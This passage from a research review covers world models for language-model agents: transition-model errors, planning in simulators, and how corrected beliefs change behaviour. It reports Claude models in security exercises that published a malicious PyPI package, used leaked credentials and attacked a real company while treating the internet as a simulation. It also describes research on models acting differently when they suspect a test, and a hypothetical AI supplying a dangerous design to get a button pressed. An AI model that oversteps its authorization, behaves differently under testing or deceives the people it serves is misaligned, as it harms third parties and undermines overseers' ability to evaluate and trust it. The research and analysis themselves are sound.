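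The planner may also try actions that were rare in the training data, which the model has had little chance to learn about. Accuracy on familiar data can therefore be misleading. In an experiment in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026), one model stored 10,000 transitions and answered each new question with the nearest stored case. It exactly reproduced eight out of eight runs of the kind it had seen, but was right only 30% of the time on tests designed to cover every branch of the rules.

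One defence is to lower the predicted reward wherever the model is uncertain. In another, Eysenbach and colleagues train a classifier to tell real transitions from the model's, and penalize the policy for relying on transitions that look unreal. Both defences limit the harm from the model's errors but don't correct them.

### Training agents to predict what their actions do

The same language model can choose actions and predict their results, so developers can train an agent directly on the consequences of its actions. In *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), researchers started with expert demonstrations. In each state the expert had reached, they let the agent try several other actions and recorded the results, such as an error message after it entered an invalid date. They trained the agent first to predict these results and then to imitate the expert.

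In tests of three models with three to eight billion weights on eight benchmarks, learning to predict outcomes beat imitation alone in all 24 comparisons. The smallest gain was 0.9 points, on answering questions with a search tool. The largest was on WebShop, a simulated online shop, where one model's success rate rose from 41.8% to 60.2%.

Both methods used the same number of training steps, so longer training doesn't explain the gains. But the agents that learned to predict had also seen many more situations, which might have helped even if they hadn't learned which actions caused which results.

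One comparison suggests that learning the results of the alternative actions mattered. The researchers trained an agent to prefer the expert's action over the same alternatives, without showing it what the alternatives led to. This raised WebShop success from 47.3% to 53.1%, while training to predict the results raised it to 58.6%. The preference training was unstable, however, so it may not have been a strong baseline.

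Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents*. They trained agents with reinforcement learning on WebShop and ALFWorld, a text simulator of household tasks. The agents also learned from the same experience to predict what they would observe after each action. For comparison, the researchers trained other copies on false outcomes.

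| Added to reinforcement learning | ALFWorld success | WebShop success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70.0% | 60.6% |
| Real outcomes | 77.9% | 68.6% |
| Real outcomes, paired with the wrong actions | 72.2% | 61.2% |
| Random tokens | 69.8% | 60.8% |
| Real outcomes, with the standard training loss | 68.5% | 57.2% |

Most of the benefit came from learning what each action does, rather than from practice at predicting text. Mismatched outcomes also gave the model that practice, but they provided only 2.2 of the 7.9 points gained on ALFWorld and 0.6 of the 8.0 on WebShop.

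The researchers ran these controls on only one model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The study's largest gain came from another model, a small Llama, whose WebShop success rate rose from 4.0% to 62.2%. Without the extra training, this model almost never earned a reward, so it had little to learn from. Predicting outcomes gave it something to learn until it began to succeed. It isn't clear how much of the gain depended on the outcomes being correct.

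The last row of the table is an example of objective mismatch. The standard loss for a token with predicted probability $p$ is $-\log p$, which pushes the model to improve with a strength of $1-p$. This push is strongest for tokens the model can hardly predict, such as random product codes. Lu and colleagues instead used $1-p$ as the loss, which changes the strength of the push to $p(1-p)$. For a token with probability 0.01, the push falls from 0.99 to about 0.01. They also ignored any token that already had a probability above 0.2. The most useful training therefore left the model's predictions much less accurate than they could have been.

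### Choosing what to predict

An observation may also leave out what the agent needs to know. In *Beyond Next-Observation Prediction*, Cai, Yang and colleagues (2026) had the agent choose what to learn about. In each state, the agent lists three beliefs about the environment and three questions whose answers could change its next action. A larger language model corrects the beliefs and answers the questions using relevant records found by searching other attempts. The agent then trains on the resulting text.

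After this training and a short stage of imitation, the smallest agent completed 24.7% of ALFWorld tasks. An agent trained only by imitation completed 12.0%, and one that learned to predict observations before imitating completed 3.1%. After reinforcement learning, the three agents completed 83.1%, 74.0% and 76.8%, respectively. Compared with imitation alone, learning to predict observations lowered the completion rate before reinforcement learning and raised it slightly afterward. The imitation stage used only 32 demonstrations, which may be too few to turn a model that has just learned to write observations back into one that acts.

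The chosen targets kept their advantage when both methods used the same number of training tokens. They also kept it when a seven-billion-parameter agent wrote its own targets, so the advantage didn't depend on a stronger teacher. An agent trained on lessons drawn from the same evidence, but without the list of beliefs and questions, completed 20.8% of tasks after imitation training.

Better targets don't necessarily mean more accurate beliefs, though. People who checked a small sample of the targets judged only 70% of them factually correct. Agents trained on these targets also wrote longer reasoning on WebShop, with 168 tokens per response compared with 121 for agents trained on observations. Reasoning helps agents act on what they know, so some of the gain may come from the extra reasoning. Cai and colleagues didn't report training an agent on deliberately false targets, which would have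 helped separate the effect of accurate beliefs from the effect of longer reasoning.

### When the simulator is perfect

An agent doesn't have to learn how its world works if it can consult a simulator. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) gave an exact copy of the environment to nine vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Before acting, an agent could try an action in the copy and see what happened. The tasks included navigating rooms, controlling a robot arm and solving grid puzzles.

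The simulator was always right, but it made little difference for the best agents and hurt most of the others:

| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

The four models not shown all did worse with access. When the researchers required every agent to simulate before acting, average success fell further. Results did improve on some individual tasks. GPT-5 rose from 77% to 89% at crossing a frozen lake without falling through a hole, a task where simulating a step first is obviously useful.

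Agents often failed by simulating repeatedly without making progress. They also misread the results or lost track of the task. Runs with more simulator calls succeeded less often, though agents may have called the simulator more when they were already stuck. Each simulated action also used up one of a limited number of steps, so some agents may have failed because they ran out of steps rather than because they misunderstood what they saw.

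These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer agents may use simulators better. Still, the experiment shows that a correct prediction is of little use to an agent that can't determine when to request it or how to use it. The earlier experiments, in which agents didn't act on their own beliefs, found a similar problem with information already inside the model.

### Plans that work only inside the model

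Researchers have also had agents plan inside simulators that are language models. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the responses of several text environments. Seven agents carried out tasks in this simulator, and the researchers then replayed the agents' actions in the real environment.

On ALFWorld, the trained model predicted the next response exactly 99.9% of the time. The replayed actions succeeded in 59.2% of tasks, close to the 61.5% that agents achieved in the real environment. On WebShop, where the model was right 79% of the time, replayed actions succeeded in 20.1% of tasks, compared with 30.2% for agents in the real environment. The two environments differ in many other ways, but the results are what one would expect if prediction errors make plans fail.

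Prediction is much harder when the outcome depends on what other people will do. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, studied Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret and the orders take effect at the same time. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model, finetuned on records of human games, predicted the entire next board correctly 65.1% of the time when given every player's orders. This fell to 20.8% when it was given only the agent's own orders, which are all an agent knows when it plans.

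An agent played Diplomacy against six copies of an existing program, both in the real game and inside language models that simulated it. The agent won if it finished ten rounds with at least as many supply centres, the territories that players compete for, as it had at the start. When a finetuned model had to predict the opponents' orders, the agent won more often inside the model than in the real game. Replaying those orders in the real game led to far fewer wins than when the agent planned in the real game itself.

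The models also predicted effects that didn't exist. When the researchers changed the agent's orders in a way that made no difference to the next board, the eight-billion-parameter model still predicted a difference 59.6% of the time. The rate fell to 29.4% when the model was also given the other players' orders. Without them, it had apparently predicted different opponent moves for each version of the agent's orders and attributed the resulting differences to the agent.

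In another test, the agent proposed up to ten sets of orders in each round and chose the one that led to the best predicted board. When the model was given the other players' orders, the agent did nearly as well as it would have with the real rules of the game. Without them, it gained almost nothing from having more options. The predicted benefit of its choice kept growing as it compared more options, but the real benefit didn't. The same thing happened in the example with 1,000 equally good plans.

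The agent and the model's weights were the same in both conditions, so extra training can't explain why the agent chose better when the predictions were more accurate. Of the results on language models discussed here, this is the clearest evidence that accuracy can improve decisions.

A related result is harder to interpret. Policies trained on 1,000 real games succeeded 47.5% of the time, compared with 55.0% if they started from a world model trained on 20,000 transitions and 59.5% if they started from one trained on 320,000. The second world model predicted more accurately, but it was also trained on 16 times as much data from the game.

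### World models written as code

If someone can state the rules of a world, a language model can turn them into a program instead of predicting each step itself. Schwoebel and colleagues accept such a program only if it runs properly and never breaks declared conditions, such as a quantity staying at or above zero. A second language model can also check the program against the rules.

In three small worlds, with eight 20-step test runs in each, the accepted programs predicted every state exactly in all 24 runs. The same language model, predicting one step at a time, made at least one error in every run. Small errors compound here too, so even at 95% accuracy per step, only about 36% of 20-step runs would be free of errors. A program with the right rules makes no such errors in a run of any length.

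Schwoebel and colleagues report that planning through checked code worked better than planning through the language model's own predictions. A planner using the code could solve a key-and-door task, like the one used throughout the research on grids, without any training. DreamerV3, a well-known learned world model, needed 9,640 interactions before its first success, but it had to discover the rules that the program was given at the start. In comparisons with a language model, the planner may fail because it can't parse the model's answer, even when the prediction is right, so researchers should count formatting failures separately from false predictions.

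The checks also don't guarantee that the rules are correct. When the researchers used a weaker model to write the code, every program passed, but none was right in all cases. Such a program would make the same mistake every time, and a planner could exploit that mistake just as it exploits a neural network's errors. A mistake in a program is at least easier to find and correct, because people can read the line that causes it.

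### Accuracy or extra training?

Training on false outcomes is the most direct way to separate learning about the world from practice at processing text. But if the false outcomes mislead the agent, the true ones can seem more helpful than they are, so the comparison also needs an agent with no extra training. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, copies trained on false outcomes did about as well as the copy with no extra training, or slightly better, so harm from false outcomes doesn't explain the difference between training on true outcomes and training on false ones.

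Schwoebel and colleagues trained a model to diagnose patients in 256 invented medical specialties and varied only the proportion of training diagnoses that were false. Accuracy in new specialties fell steadily from 35% with no false diagnoses to 19% when all were false. Guessing from how common each disease was would have been right 23% of the time, so training on only false diagnoses did some harm.

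In a second test, models had to work out the hidden rule behind a list of numbers. A model trained on correct answers solved 40% of new problems, and one trained on random answers solved 6%. The untrained model scored 0% because it wrote explanations when the test expected only a list, so using it as the baseline would have confused learning the format with learning to find rules. In both tests, though, the models were trained on the kind of answer they had to give, so the results show the value of correct examples more than the value of a correct world model.

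The two-route example suggests a sharper test for someone correcting a belief. Suppose an agent believes the risky route succeeds 85% of the time, but the true figure is 70%. A researcher could train one copy on documents that give the true figure and another on equally long documents that give 90%. When the safe route is worth 0.80, only the first copy should switch to it. When the safe route is worth 0.50, both copies should still take the risky route, which is better at any of these probabilities. If the first copy takes the safe route even then, the training has probably made it more cautious as well as correcting its belief.

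## Can a corrected belief change what an agent pursues?

Most corrections should change what an agent does without changing its goal. An agent that learns the door is locked, for example, goes to fetch the key but still wants to reach the goal square. Some corrections, though, could show that something the goal refers to doesn't exist, and the agent would then have to work out what to pursue instead. Researchers have studied the first kind of correction in language models by changing whether a model believes it is being tested. Work on the second kind is still mostly theoretical.

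### Making a model suspect a test

If a model behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested, it could pass every safety test and then do harm in use. Researchers call this suspicion "evaluation awareness."

In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) changed how strongly three models, each with 32 billion weights, suspected that they were being tested. They started with 2,587 pairs of harmful requests. One request in each pair named a plausible website or organization, and the other named an obviously made-up one, which hinted at a test. Another language model picked out passages where the models' reasoning considered that they might be in a test. A linear probe was trained to tell these passages from ordinary ones, and its accuracy was 93 to 95%. Abdelnabi and Salem then found the 800 rows of weights that best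 matched the probe's direction for "test". They added a multiple of that direction to these rows to make a model more suspicious, or subtracted one to make it less suspicious.

The edits changed what the models wrote. In QwQ, the share of responses that mentioned a test rose from 17.7% to 57.9% after one edit and fell to 0.8% after the other. To see whether the models also acted differently, Abdelnabi and Salem gave them 150 harmful tasks, such as forging a transcript from a real university, and counted how often they used a document tool they had been given.

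| Model | Unedited | Less suspicious of a test | More suspicious of a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 36.2% | 28.8% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3 | 20.1% | 41.8% | 22.2% |
| Distill-Qwen | 12.0% | 9.4% | 27.5% |

Suspecting a test can make an agent more or less likely to carry out a harmful task, depending on its aims. An agent that mainly wants to avoid harm may go ahead because it believes nobody will get hurt, while one that mainly wants to pass will refuse. QwQ and Distill-Qwen behaved as if they cared about harm. Even before the edits, QwQ carried out 69.7% of the tasks when the university was made up. Qwen3 forged twice as many documents once it was less suspicious, as if it had been refusing in order to pass. If so, making it more suspicious should have reduced its forgeries, but it didn't, so the edits may have changed something besides the belief.

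### How much of the change came from the belief?

Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) looked for such side effects in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*. They compared each neuron's activity in sentences that mentioned a test with its activity in the rest of the same reasoning. They then took the 5,000 neurons that differed most and fixed each one at its average activity in the sentences that didn't mention a test. Before the intervention, 12.6 to 51.8% of responses mentioned a test, depending on the model and benchmark. Afterward, at most 1.4% did.

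QwQ, one of the models they used, also refused fewer harmful requests. By contrast, QwQ carried out fewer harmful tasks when Abdelnabi and Salem made it less suspicious. The two teams used different tasks and edits, so both results may be right, but they can't both describe how QwQ generally behaves when it stops suspecting a test.

Feng and colleagues considered three ways in which their edit could reduce refusals. The model's own remark about a test is no longer in its context when it writes its answer. The model may also be less inclined to represent the situation as a test, whatever it writes. Or the edited neurons may promote refusal directly, in which case the edit would reduce refusals without changing what the model believes.

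To measure the direct push, they found a "refusal direction" $\hat{r}$ in each layer, based on the average difference between activations when the model refuses and when it complies. If $o$ is the layer's normal output and $\Delta$ is the change that the edit makes to it, they used

$$u = o + (I - \hat{r}\hat{r}^T)\Delta$$

which removes the part of the change that lies along $\hat{r}$. With two-number activations and $\hat{r} = (1,0)$, a change of $(-3, 2)$ becomes $(0, 2)$. The edit still suppresses talk of tests but no longer pushes directly against refusal.

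On 440 harmful questions, the direct push accounted for 48 to 57% of the drop in refusals. The missing remarks accounted for 4 to 10%, and possibly none. A weaker internal belief could explain at most the remaining 39 to 47%, which also includes the effect of any other internal changes. Attributing the whole drop to the changed belief would therefore have been wrong for at least half of it.

It is also hard to confirm that the belief has changed. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found that a probe could tell benchmark questions from ordinary users' messages in all six models they studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. But the probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, and the correlation stayed below 0.19. Benchmark questions differ from ordinary messages in many ways, so the probe may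 have detected something other than a belief about being in a test. However, pushing activations along the probe's direction made models talk about tests more.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* checked such methods against a known signal. The researchers trained a model to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it believed it was being tested, without mentioning this in its reasoning. On one set of harmful requests, the rate of signed answers rose from 5% to 94% when the prompt said the model was in an evaluation. On a standard knowledge test, telling the model that this was not an evaluation cut the rate from 99.7% to 0.1%. Telling it that it was in deployment left the rate at 98.3%, perhaps because a deployed model can still be tested. The researchers then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations. The best of ten probes had a median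 AUROC of only 0.66 across four benchmarks, and the best reading from the Jacobian lens reached 0.72.

A sentence in the prompt therefore seems to change this belief more reliably than researchers can read it. Such a sentence can also change a model's behavior. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values slant their answers, reports that a note saying the prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the slant. However, the note also said the evaluation was "designed to test your behavior", which a model could easily take as a request to be careful.

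Safety testers want to change the belief in the other direction, so that a model acts as it would outside a test. Sutradhar and Roger developed their method partly for this purpose, but their first attempts to use it in safety audits failed. The small models they studied often already acted as if they believed the scenario in an ordinary prompt, so the method had little to improve.

### Models that took the internet for a simulation

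In 2026, Claude models acted on a false belief of this kind, though no researcher had edited them. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models broke into real systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, the model's task was to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of text. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access.

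Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository for Python packages, so that its target would install it. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout its reasoning, the model described the internet as a simulation.

The evidence did not support this. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the result of each action, one at a time and out of context, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognized such signs after only 1% of its actions.

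Anthropic then altered the evidence at points in the record and reran the model from there. Adding signs that the system was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% of runs, the same as before. Only a direct statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated place to upload it in 22% of runs.

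A simple calculation shows why this leaves the cause uncertain. Suppose finishing the task is worth $G$ to an agent, and harming a real system counts as a loss of $H$. If the agent gives the system a probability $r$ of being real, it should go ahead when

$$G > rH$$

If harm counts for 20 times as much as the task, the agent stops once $r$ passes 5%, but if harm counts for only 1.1 times as much, it continues until $r$ passes about 91%. Mythos 5 could have continued because it gave so little weight to harm that only near-certainty would stop it. It could also have continued because it thought the target was very unlikely to be real, even though it said this was possible. In one rerun, it put the chance at 5%, then lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% when asked why it was continuing. More accurate beliefs would have stopped either agent, but the one that gives little weight to harm would still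 be dangerous whenever the evidence was unclear.

Other results point to disposition. When Anthropic added a reminder that only the named systems were part of the exercise, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came last, but 40% of the time if three of the model's own turns followed it, even though the rule had not changed. Anthropic judged the conduct reckless, meaning that the model was willing to risk harm to finish its task.

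In another incident, correcting the model's belief about whether its target was real would have made little difference. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as that of its fictional target. When asked at various points, it answered that the company was real 89% of the time and that it had authorization 75% of the time. Adding a record showing that the business was years old barely changed how often the model went on to use the company's system (69% before and 67% after). A banner saying that access was not permitted cut this to 23%, and a note from the operator stopped it completely. The model's false belief was about permission, but it almost never considered whether it had permission, which is a fault in how it acts as much as in what it believes.

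An agent's goals can also shape its beliefs. An unreleased research model lost contact with its target when the machine shut down on schedule. It then tested whether the internet was real and concluded that it was a complete replica. The model read 31% of its evidence as signs of a real internet, while a separate copy, shown the same evidence piece by piece, read 66% that way. When Anthropic reran the episode with unmistakable evidence, the model attacked nothing real but always looked for other targets that might be simulated. When the instructions let it give up without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target. An agent like this may undo a correction, because it will keep finding reasons to think that attacking the next target is acceptable.

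In simulated versions of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and they were less likely to do severe harm when they reached that conclusion. Anthropic warns that the rates depend on how the test works. In these runs, the models that suspected a simulation were right.

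In July, Anthropic said that its models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

### A goal stated in terms that no longer apply

In all these cases, the goal still made sense after the correction. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) asks what happens when it doesn't. His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it has a better model of the world, but its goal refers to things that the model may not contain. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis. An agent's ontology is the set of states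 and objects it uses to describe its world.

One way to avoid an ontological crisis is to define the goal by the agent's own observations or by a reward signal, which stay the same whatever the agent learns. De Blanc objects that the people who build an agent care about what it does to the world. The signal is only a proxy for that, and the agent may learn to manipulate it. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) raises the same concern about agents that alter their own observations, and proposes defining the goal over a model of the environment that the agent learns. This requires some assumptions about the environment in advance, and if they are wrong, the agent faces an ontological crisis again.

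De Blanc's own proposal is to translate the goal. He considers models with a finite number of hidden states. For each action $x$, a table $T^x$ gives the transition probabilities, and a table $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. A map $\phi$ assigns every state $s'$ in the new model a probability distribution over the states $s$ in the old one. The value of a new state is then the average value of its old counterparts:

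$$U_1(s') = \sum_s \phi(s \mid s')\, U_0(s)$$

To choose $\phi$, he also needs a map $\psi$ from old states to new ones, and he requires each model to be able to stand in for the other. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting the result of an action there and translating back should give nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The two models should also predict the same observations. If $D$ is the KL divergence, the maps should make this sum as small as possible:

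$$\sum_x \left[ D(T_1^x \,\|\, \psi T_0^x \phi) + D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x \psi) \right] + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0 \phi) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1 \psi)$$

De Blanc tried this on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and sees only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. It believes the corridor has four cells and wants to stand in the rightmost one. Then it learns that there are five. A search from random starting points found the map in the second column below. The third column gives the values for de Blanc's goal. The fourth gives the values under the same map for an agent that wanted to stand in old cell 3.

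| New cell | Counterpart in the old corridor | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cell 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Cell 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | Cell 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Cell 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Cell 4 | 1 | 0 |

With the original goal, the agent goes to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. The goal of standing in old cell 3 is less clear. Whoever set it may have wanted the agent one step from the right end, which is now cell 4, or two steps from the left end, which is now cell 3. These were the same place in the old corridor, so the goal didn't specify which one mattered. The map favors cell 4 because of the corridor's structure, but the reason for the goal can't be determined from that structure.

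De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also doesn't cover agents whose sensors change or models with continuous states.

### Values that depend on a person's picture of the world

A similar problem arises between a person and an AI system. John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* describes a hypothetical AI that tries to learn what someone wants by having them rank pictures of possible worlds. If a genocide is taking place out of view in one of those worlds, the person may rank that world as high as one without a genocide. They would still prefer the world without it, because they care about what is actually happening, but their rankings reflect only what they can see.

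Wentworth concludes that people's values are functions of latent variables, which are things in their world models that they infer but don't observe, such as whether a friend is happy. These variables may not correspond to anything in the AI's model or in the world. For example, someone may want the ghosts of their ancestors to be at peace. If an AI has an accurate model of the world, nothing in that model corresponds to the ghosts, and the person's values don't specify what to do instead.

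One repair is to search automatically for the closest match between the two models and report an error when there isn't one. Such errors should be rare if the natural abstraction hypothesis is right that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts. But researchers could match up an Othello network's two copies of the board only because they had the same games in both vocabularies. A near match may not be good enough either. A follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* argues that an approximate version of someone's values is almost never safe to optimize. A planner would exploit the approximation's errors, just as it exploits errors in a transition model.

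A person might also not want the match that fits best. One proposal is therefore that an AI should work from the person's beliefs as well as their values, so that its plans make sense to them. If an AI believes the moon is made of cheese and the person doesn't, the person has no reason to trust its plans, however well it knows their values. People are often wrong, though, and a plan based on their mistakes may serve them badly. The AI could instead use the beliefs they would endorse on reflection, but nobody knows how to work out what those are.

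Another option is to state the goal in terms of a loose description of the world and keep that description fixed. The agent may adopt any more detailed theory that comes with a translation back into the loose description. The goal then always has a meaning, but the agent can never accept a theory without such a translation, even if the theory is true.

Understanding the right concept doesn't make a model pursue it. A capable language model already knows what people mean by most words and could work out what a better-informed person would mean by them, which would help with finding the right concept. But suppose training has taught an AI to get someone to press a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power plant. The AI may fully understand that the design should be safe and still supply one whose dangers the person won't notice until after pressing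 the button.

### Telling a changed belief from a changed goal

When a correction changes an agent's behaviour, testing whether its goal has stayed the same requires evidence of its belief that doesn't come from that behaviour. No current method reliably reads whether an agent believes it is being tested, so the tester should change the belief in several ways, such as with new evidence, a plain statement and an edit to the activations, and see whether the behaviour changes in the same way each time. Edits also need a check like the one by Feng and colleagues, to rule out that they changed the behaviour directly rather than through the belief.

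The tester could then check how much risk the agent accepts. Suppose that before the correction, the agent enters a system only if it thinks the chance that the system is real is below 25%. Evidence that raises its estimate for one system from 5% to 50% should make it stay out of that system. When the tester states the chances for other systems, the agent's threshold should still be 25%. If the threshold has dropped to 10%, the agent now gives more weight to harm or less to its task, so the training has changed more than a belief. This test works only if the agent accepts the stated chances, because its choices alone don't show whether its beliefs or its values have changed.

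Removing the new evidence should also bring the old behaviour back. The tester should check this in fresh runs, because Mythos 5 tended to continue whatever it had been doing. If the correction came from training, the tester should also check how the model responds to further training, since the documents that presented reward hacking as helpful failed at that stage.

When a correction replaces the terms of the goal, the tester has to decide beforehand which translations of the goal would count as keeping it, then find situations in which they lead to different actions. For the agent that wanted to stand in old cell 3, going to cell 4 of the longer corridor fits one translation and going to cell 3 fits another. Going to cell 1 fits neither, and would suggest that the goal has changed. The tester should also check that the agent goes to cell 3 in a corridor that really has four cells, where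 the old goal still applies. An agent that passes both tests has kept its goal under some translation. Whether that translation is the right one depends on why someone wanted the agent in that cell, which the agent's behaviour can't show.
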